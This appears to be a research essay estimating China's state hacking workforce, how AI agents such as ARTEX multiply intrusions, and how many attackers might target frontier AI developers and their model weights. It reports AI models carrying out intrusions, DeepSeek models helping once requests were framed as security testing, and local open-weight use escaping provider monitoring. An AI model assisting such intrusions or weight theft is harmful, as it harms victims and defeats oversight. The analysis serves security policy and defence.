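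The formula uses the share of human labour that AI saves, which can be much lower than the share of the activity that AI carries out. Suppose an intrusion used to take an operator 100 hours and now takes 40 hours of choosing, checking and approving. The AI might send 90 percent of the requests, but it saves only 60 percent of the operator's time, so the operator can carry out 2.5 times as many intrusions in the same hours.

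False results can also reduce the gain. At ten minutes per review, the top of the range in Anthropic's first example, an operator could review 48 AI attacks in an eight-hour day. If one report in four needed another two hours of checking, the average would rise to 40 minutes and the operator could review only 12.

Operators are also only part of the workforce. If AI helps with jobs that make up a share *w* of all the labour, and everyone else works at the old speed, the gain for the whole organisation is:

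gain = 1 ÷ (1 − *a* × *w*)

| Share of the organisation's labour that AI helps with | AI does 80% of it | AI does 90% of it | AI does all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 10 | No fixed limit |
| 75% | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 37.5% | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

The last row matches the invented organisation from the first section, where 150 of the 400 people working on foreign hacking were operators. Even an AI that did all of the operators' work would raise the organisation's output by only 60 percent.

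That result assumes that the organisation can move spare operators into other jobs. Often it can't, because a person who is good at breaking into networks may not read Vietnamese or understand satellite engineering. Suppose a service steals data from 100 networks a month and its analysts can process data from 120. If AI makes the operators ten times as productive, they will steal from 1,000 networks a month, but the analysts will still only be able to process data from 120. The service's customers will receive reports on 20 percent more networks than before, and the data from the other 880 will go unread.

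This is a realistic problem for China, since even i-Soon struggled to process what it stole. But AI can also help with the analysis. Claude sorted stolen files in the 2025 campaign. If AI did half of the analysts' work in the example, they could cover 240 networks. The bottleneck also matters less when the aim is sabotage, because a group like Volt Typhoon needs access more than reports.

The same formula shows why an old headcount is hard to use. The FBI's ratio implied very roughly 21,000 operators in 2023. If AI made each of them five to ten times as productive, they could do the work of 105,000 to 210,000 operators without AI, or China could keep its output steady with only 2,100 to 4,200 operators. An outsider who saw five times as many intrusions would not know whether China had hired more people or given its existing staff better software.

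### Large staffs, small teams and defenders

Small teams probably gain the most relative to their size. In its alert, the FBI warned that ARTEX lets small groups run many campaigns at once and lets people with little technical skill carry out complex intrusions. With a tool like ARTEX, dozens of i-Soon's employees might be able to break into a poorly protected network, instead of four or five. The number of operators could then jump without any hiring, and it would be unclear whether to count a salesperson who types a goal into the program.

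A large service may still gain more in total. A crew of ten that becomes ten times as productive gains the equivalent of 90 people, while a service of 1,000 that becomes 50 percent more productive gains the equivalent of 500. China also has many customers with long target lists, and it already employs linguists and analysts who can use some of the extra data.

At least in the ARTEX attacks, AI has so far done more to increase the number of attacks than to make difficult ones possible. *Microsoft* (Greig, 2026), a story on that company's findings, reports that the program uses existing tools and techniques and does not hide its activity by default. Joe Lin, the chief executive of the American hacking company Twenty, told the news site Nextgov that attackers who move this fast give up stealth and depth. An intelligence service that wants to stay in a network for five years may prefer a patient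 person, and the scarcity of elite researchers still matters for the best-defended targets. But this evidence covers one free tool in its first few months. A service could instruct AI agents to work slowly and quietly, and to look for new flaws as well as old ones.

ARTEX sends many different requests in a short time, often from one source, and this noise can alert defenders. *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that such tools leave recognisable traces. But a warning helps only if somebody acts on it in time. If an intrusion takes three hours and the security team normally needs a day to respond, doubling the team will not help much. The FBI therefore wants basic responses, such as cancelling stolen credentials and isolating affected computers, to run automatically, with staff reviewing them afterwards, according to *FBI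 says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026).

Defenders can use the same models to raise their productivity, as Anthropic did when it analysed the data from the 2025 campaign. If both sides gained equally, a ratio of 50 to one would not change. In late 2026, however, the attackers seemed to be ahead. *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026) describes defenders as overwhelmed, and *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (AsiaOne, 2026) states that job cuts had depleted CISA. Attackers can also start using a new tool immediately, while defenders must first check that an automatic response will not shut down a hospital.

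Noisy attacks could also make public counts of incidents rise faster than the hacking itself. Those incidents may become harder to sort into groups too, because Chinese spies, North Korean spies and ordinary criminals now leave traces of the same program.

### Which models China's hackers can use

The 2025 campaign depended on a model from the American company Anthropic, which banned the accounts once it found them. Chinese hackers have other ways to get access. Amazon saw several China-linked groups use ARTEX to steal credentials for AI services, then use those credentials to run the AI that searched for more. Google has disrupted attempts to copy the abilities of its Gemini models by querying them, though it traced these attempts to researchers and companies around the world, not China in particular.

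China's own models are the most dependable option. The FBI studied attacker-controlled ARTEX installations and found mostly Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. These were capable enough, fairly cheap, and helped without visible reluctance when users described the work as security testing. The attackers could have connected ARTEX to Claude or GPT, so their choice suggests that many intrusions do not need the strongest model.

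DeepSeek publishes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that such models trail the best closed ones at hacking by six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). If the same gap applied a year earlier, open-weight models would have matched the Claude of September 2025 by about March or April 2026. ARTEX appeared in July, which fits this timing but does not prove that the models' progress made ARTEX possible.

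A gap of six or seven months is short compared with the years it takes to train a good operator. The gap may matter more against well-defended networks, where the newest models could find flaws that older ones miss, and defenders with early access could fix those flaws first. But many organisations take longer than seven months to replace old equipment, and hackers can still attack that equipment with an older model.

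Open-weight models also make hacking harder to detect. Anthropic discovered the 2025 campaign because the hackers used Claude through its service. If a Chinese agency runs a model on its own computers, no foreign company can see the requests or block them. The cases that AI companies publish will therefore leave out hackers who run models this way.

### What to measure instead of staff

Computing power is the most obvious alternative to headcount as a measure, since every AI agent needs chips to run on. If each attempted intrusion used an assumed $100 of computing, $1 million would pay for 10,000 attempts. At i-Soon's estimated pay, the same sum would employ 75 to 120 people for a year. Measuring computing power has the same weakness as measuring a unit's floor space, because outsiders may learn how many chips a data centre holds but not what share of them runs hacking tools. The thefts that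 Amazon saw also mean that the victims may be paying for some of the computing.

Access to models is easier to measure. Researchers can download China's open-weight models, test their hacking ability and estimate how many months they trail the best American ones. They can update these estimates every few months, and they don't need secret staff lists to do it. But the estimates leave out any stronger models that the Chinese government keeps to itself. They also leave out the software around the model, which matters a great deal. In a later analysis of misuse, Anthropic predicted that this software will be a better sign of which hackers are most dangerous than the techniques they ask a model for.

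The stock of exploits limits what the agents can attack. ARTEX mostly tries known flaws that victims have not fixed, so for this kind of attack the number of unpatched systems matters as much as the number of exploits. The more than 200 exploits in QScan and the roughly ten known Chinese zero-days a year give only a rough idea of the stock. It also shrinks as victims install fixes, so a count may be out of date within months.

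Estimates still need to count people, but the useful figure is the number of supervisors rather than of all hackers. These are people who can choose worthwhile targets, recognise when a model has made something up and take over when an attack gets difficult. Suppose a service has 50 supervisors and each can handle 12 AI attacks a day, as in the earlier example, for a total of 600. If the service has computing power for only 400 attacks a day, hiring another 50 supervisors would add nothing, but if it has enough for 6,000, hiring them would double its output.

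## How much effort could fall on a few AI developers

A handful of companies, most of them American, build the strongest AI models. The total size of China's hacking workforce matters less to them than the number of people who would try to break into any one of them. No public source gives that number. The best evidence comes from how the Chinese state assigns targets, and from an earlier campaign to obtain a technology that only a few foreign firms had.

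### How a company becomes a target

Kozy, who used to work for the FBI and the security company CrowdStrike, testified in 2022 that Chinese officials turn the technology gaps in national plans into specific intelligence requirements. He listed artificial intelligence as a priority, along with aircraft engines, vaccines, computer chips and about 20 other subjects. He thinks a government agency for defence science and industry sends the requirements to the MSS and most likely to the PLA. One of the agency's departments also collects information by sending its members on trips with Chinese scientists.

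Within the MSS, a provincial bureau may do the work itself or pass it to a contractor. Some contractors have formal agreements, while others receive only directions and a list of what the ministry wants. A contractor can also pick a target itself and look for a buyer afterwards, as the i-Soon case showed.

Kozy could not tell how the MSS and the PLA divide the requirements, or whether they compete for them. Security companies had often found several Chinese groups taking the same information from the same network, with different operators and tools. He expected coordination to improve after the PLA created the Strategic Support Force, but the PLA has since dissolved that force.

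Several bodies could therefore attack one AI developer without anyone in Beijing deciding how many people should do so in total. If two provincial bureaus each assigned 10 people, a PLA unit assigned 20, and a contractor added five in the hope of selling what they stole, the company would face 45 people, some of whom might be stealing the same files.

### The jet-engine campaign

The best-documented precedent is a campaign by the MSS's Jiangsu bureau to steal jet-engine technology. In December 2009 Comac, China's state-owned aircraft maker, chose a Western engine for its new C919 airliner. The government then told Comac and another state company to develop a Chinese equivalent, according to a CrowdStrike study described in Computer Weekly's *Researchers reveal the cyber campaign that built China's new airliner*. CrowdStrike believes that state companies helped identify the technology they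 could not make and that the intelligence services were then assigned to get it. The first known intrusion came in January 2010, and the last ended in May 2015.

The U.S. Department of Justice charged ten people in *United States of America v. Zhang Zhang-Gui* (2018) and four more in related cases.

| Role | People charged | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Officers who ran the campaign | Zha Rong, Chai Meng | 2 |
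| Hackers | Liu Chunliang, Zhang Zhang-Gui, Gao Hong Kun, Zhuang Xiaowei, Ma Zhiqi | 5 |
| Insiders at a French engine maker | Gu Gen, Tian Xi | 2 |
| Zhang's friend | Li Xiao | 1 |
| Related cases | Xu Yanjun (officer), Yu Pingan (malware developer), Zheng Xiaoqing (employee of the American engine maker GE), Ji Chaoqun (US Army reservist) | 4 |

Kozy counts Li among the bureau's operators, but the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Intelligence Officers and Their Recruited Hackers and Insiders Conspired to Steal* puts him in a separate conspiracy, in which he used malware from Zhang for the pair's own criminal ends. Leaving him out gives 13 people, which is a minimum because the indictment refers to other conspirators without naming them. It also mentions an unnamed intelligence officer and an uncharged associate of Liu's, but they may be Xu and Yu, so adding them could count the same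 people twice.

The indictment lists 13 victim companies, eight of them aerospace firms in the United States, Britain and France. Some of the rest were useful mainly as a way into other companies. In August 2013 Liu sent Ma a news article on how Syrian hackers had broken into an Australian company that manages web addresses. In December the group used the same method on the same company to hijack the addresses of a technology firm in San Diego. Over the next six weeks it got into about 40 of that firm's systems.

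The hackers also gained access by recruiting employees. In November 2013 an intelligence officer met Tian, a product manager at the French company's office in Suzhou, at a restaurant. The officer gave Tian malware and asked him three times in December whether he had planted it. Tian planted it in January 2014 with a USB drive. A month later American authorities noticed the malware and alerted France. Gu, who managed the office's computer security, passed the warning to the officer, and within hours the hackers had deleted the web domain that connected the malware to them.

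The hackers and recruiters worked closely together, but they did not always know what the other team was doing. When Gu mentioned that his company was warning staff about a fake email, the officer had to ask Chai whether Chai's team had written it. If this could happen between two teams in one bureau, it probably happens more often between separate bureaus and contractors.

China's foreign ministry called the allegations "purely groundless and fabricated" (Fortune, 2018). No court has tried the five hackers, but an American jury convicted Xu in 2021. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*, the trial evidence showed that Xu recruited insiders at the French company and directed one of them to plant malware. He also invited aviation employees to lecture at Chinese universities, and while his guests were at dinner,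 he and his colleagues hacked or copied the computers in their hotel rooms. He was still recruiting in 2017, two years after the last intrusion in the indictment.

CrowdStrike thought the campaign had saved China several years and possibly billions of dollars. Kozy agrees, but he used to work for CrowdStrike, so he is not an independent source. He also concedes he can't show that the Chinese engine is a direct copy. China did not test the engine until 2018, eight years after the first intrusion.

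If all 13 people had worked full time for the whole period, the campaign would have taken about 70 person-years, or five to six per victim company. They surely worked less than that, since the insiders had other jobs and Kozy links the same hackers to the theft of records from the US government's personnel office. Including the people prosecutors did not name would raise the total.

### RAND's five levels of attacker

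*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, sorts attackers into five levels by the resources behind a single operation. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's permission or monitoring.

| Level | People | Time | Budget | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist |
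| 2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hacker |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal group; also a company insider |
| 4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | State-sponsored group |
| 5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Top-priority operation of a leading state |

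The study drew on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies but only six government security specialists. The experts agreed much less about what attackers at the top two levels could do than about the lower three. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's work to the research ideas behind AI models and reproduced the five levels unchanged. The levels are therefore still based on the number of people involved and ignore work done by AI agents, so ten people with good agents may now belong above level 3.

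RAND believes that the leading states can each carry out level 4 operations more than 100 times a year. If this is taken literally, those operations would occupy at least 10,000 people, or 18 percent of the 55,000 hackers implied by the FBI's 50-to-one ratio. The two figures are consistent but not independent, because RAND cites the same claim by Wray as evidence of scale. RAND takes his claim to imply more than 175,000 Chinese hackers. For that to be right, the FBI would need 3,500 cyber staff, more than twice the 1,651 positions it had in 2018, so 175,000 is probably too high.

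China could easily meet some of the conditions for level 5. The thousand people required would be less than 2 percent of 55,000. The budget of $1 billion over three years would be $333 million a year, more than half of what all 55,000 would cost at i-Soon's pay. The Chinese government can afford that, but most of the money would have to be spent on exploits, equipment, bribes and the like rather than ordinary hackers' wages.

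Expertise years ahead of public knowledge is harder to establish. China's roughly ten known zero-days a year don't demonstrate it, and neither does the jet-engine campaign, in which the hackers copied a method from a news article. The known team in that campaign also put in 70 person-years, which is much closer to level 4 (100 person-years) than to level 5 (3,000, if "years" means three). A team five times as large would still have put in only about 12 percent of the level 5 figure.

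This evidence is limited because RAND says top-level operations are rare even for the most advanced states, and many of its national security experts said the vast majority of those they knew of had never become public. The levels also describe capability rather than staff numbers. A service that already has tools and servers can attack one more company with little extra effort, so it could reach level 4 or 5 with fewer people than the table suggests. China could probably mount a level 5 operation against an AI developer, but the public cases are clearer evidence of level 4 efforts.

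### From the whole workforce to a few companies

This illustration starts with total staff and narrows to the number of operators who might be targeting AI developers. The staff totals come from the FBI's ratio, and all the percentages are assumptions.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total hacking staff | 38,000 | 55,000 | 83,000 |
| Share who are operators | 15% | 37.5% | 50% |
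| Share of operators who work on foreign targets | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Share of those who work on AI developers | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| Operators working on AI developers | 3 | 144 | 1,868 |

Divided among five developers, that is less than one operator each in the low case, 29 in the middle case and 374 in the high case. The last percentage alone changes the result by a factor of 50, and the other three inputs together change it by a factor of 13. Even if China were known to have exactly 55,000 hacking staff, the total for all five developers could be anywhere from 4 operators to more than 1,200.

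Public data reveal little about that last percentage. CrowdStrike (2026) reported in June that Chinese groups were behind more than 58 percent of state-sponsored "targeted intrusions" against technology companies. This is China's share of the attacks on one sector, not the share of Chinese hacking aimed at that sector. CrowdStrike also attributes 47 percent of state-sponsored "interactive intrusions" in the same sector to a single North Korean group. The two shares add up to more than 100 percent, so they must measure different things.

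CrowdStrike says the Chinese groups it names targeted technology more than any other industry, which suggests that technology received a sizeable share of their effort, but the category is very broad. In one campaign, a group tried common passwords at more than 340 American organisations, spreading its effort widely rather than concentrating on a few AI developers. CrowdStrike's announcement, titled "China Steals AI Capabilities It Can't Build", does not name an AI developer as a victim.

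### Why the hundredth person adds less than the tenth

If several teams independently try to get into a company, each with a 20 percent chance of succeeding and a 10 percent chance of being noticed, the first few teams raise the chance that at least one gets in far more than later teams do.

| Teams | Chance that at least one gets in | Chance that the company notices at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% |
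| 5 | 67% | 41% |
| 10 | 89% | 65% |
| 20 | 99% | 88% |

Going from one team to five raises the chance of success by 47 percentage points. Going from ten to 20 adds only 10 points to the chance of success but 23 to the chance of discovery. If the company discovers one team, that can ruin the work of the others, because the company will look for more intruders and fix the flaw that let the first one in. The table also overstates how much a large number of teams helps, since real teams are not independent. They will often try the same few exploits, and if one fails for the first team, it will probably fail for the rest.

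The number of useful jobs also depends on what China wants to steal. A developer can keep a model's weights on a few well-guarded servers, which leaves few ways to reach them. The weights are also a very large file, and copying one terabyte at one megabyte per second would take more than 11 days. A second team copying another part at the same speed would halve the time but double the rate of suspicious traffic.

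Research ideas are easier to steal in many places at once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that they exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and can be given away in a short conversation. Ten more recruiters could approach ten more employees, so extra staff would remain useful for longer. They would still add to the risk, because any employee they approached could report them. The GE employee whom Xu approached in 2017 helped the FBI, which took over the correspondence. Police arrested Xu in Belgium, where he had travelled to meet his supposed source.

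China also needs these people for other targets. The breaches of CIA and FBI systems that AsiaOne and others reported in December 2026 needed supervisors, even if AI did much of the work. Before the reorganisations, a whole PLA bureau worked only on Taiwan. Kozy expects that in a war the MSS would give the military its contractors' access to foreign networks and perhaps move the contractors to less important targets. Fewer hackers might then spy on an AI developer, although some of those remaining might want to disrupt its work instead of copying it.

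### Would a small team be enough?

The jet-engine case offers some support for the view that a few patient people could do the job, which would make most of this arithmetic irrelevant. According to the indictment, one hacker, Zhuang, managed the malware at an Oregon parts supplier and stole its data for about seven months. At the French company, a large bureau's five-year effort depended at one point on a product manager with a USB drive.

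RAND's studies also support this. In the 2024 study, only eight of the 38 attack methods were probably out of reach for attackers at the three lower levels but feasible for those at level 4 or 5. The experts in the 2026 study judged that even the least capable attackers could steal research ideas through exposed passwords, badly configured systems or former employees. They considered spying through human sources the most serious threat.

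A small team is most likely to succeed when it is trying to steal an idea or has help from an insider. It is less likely to get the weights of a well-protected model, because that takes several methods in succession, and each can fail. The jet-engine hackers were attacking parts makers between 2010 and 2015, and a leading AI developer should be harder to break into. Still, RAND notes that even organisations that have invested heavily in security, including Google, Microsoft and American intelligence agencies, have suffered severe breaches.

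China's leaders could also choose to concentrate their effort. If they made one model their top priority, the share in the illustration could rise from 1 percent to 7 percent, or about 1,000 operators. The jet-engine campaign shows that the MSS can act quickly and keep going for years when a state company needs something. However, the leaders could not get good exploits or willing insiders just by ordering them, and beyond a certain point the extra people would have nothing useful to do. A very high priority would help more by giving the team the best researchers, first use of new zero-days and permission to take risks than by adding staff.

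### What has happened at AI developers

The public record contains more warnings than confirmed thefts. In one confirmed breach, in early 2023, somebody got into an internal forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work and stole details about the design of the company's technology. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) reports concern that state hackers could do the same, not evidence that they had. Chinese hackers did break into Google, which disclosed the intrusion in 2010, long before today's AI models. In the 2025 campaign that ran on Claude, hackers misused Anthropic's product, but that is not evidence that anyone broke into the company.

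In September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued a more specific warning about distillation, in which a company sends a rival's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). They accused six Chinese AI companies of doing this to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The campaigns that became public in February 2026 relied on fraudulent accounts, and Just Security notes that outsiders can't easily measure how much ability such a campaign transfers.

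Distillation does not require breaking into a network or copying the weights. The people who do it work for AI companies, so an estimate of China's hackers would leave them out. Distillation also gives China another way to get some of what hackers would try to steal, so China might need fewer hackers for this.

A report from June 2026 is much weaker evidence. Inblix (2026), a news summary site, cites a Verge story that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, one of Anthropic's most powerful models. This was a suspicion, and using a model is not the same as stealing it. In December, The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* linked the attacks on American agencies to warnings that AI developers are exposed to state espionage. The attacks make those warnings more believable, but they targeted government agencies.

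None of these reports shows that Chinese state hackers have stolen a leading model's weights. That is only weak evidence that they haven't, because a developer may not notice a theft or may decide not to announce it. OpenAI told its staff and board about the 2023 breach in April 2023, but the public learned of it from press reports in 2024.
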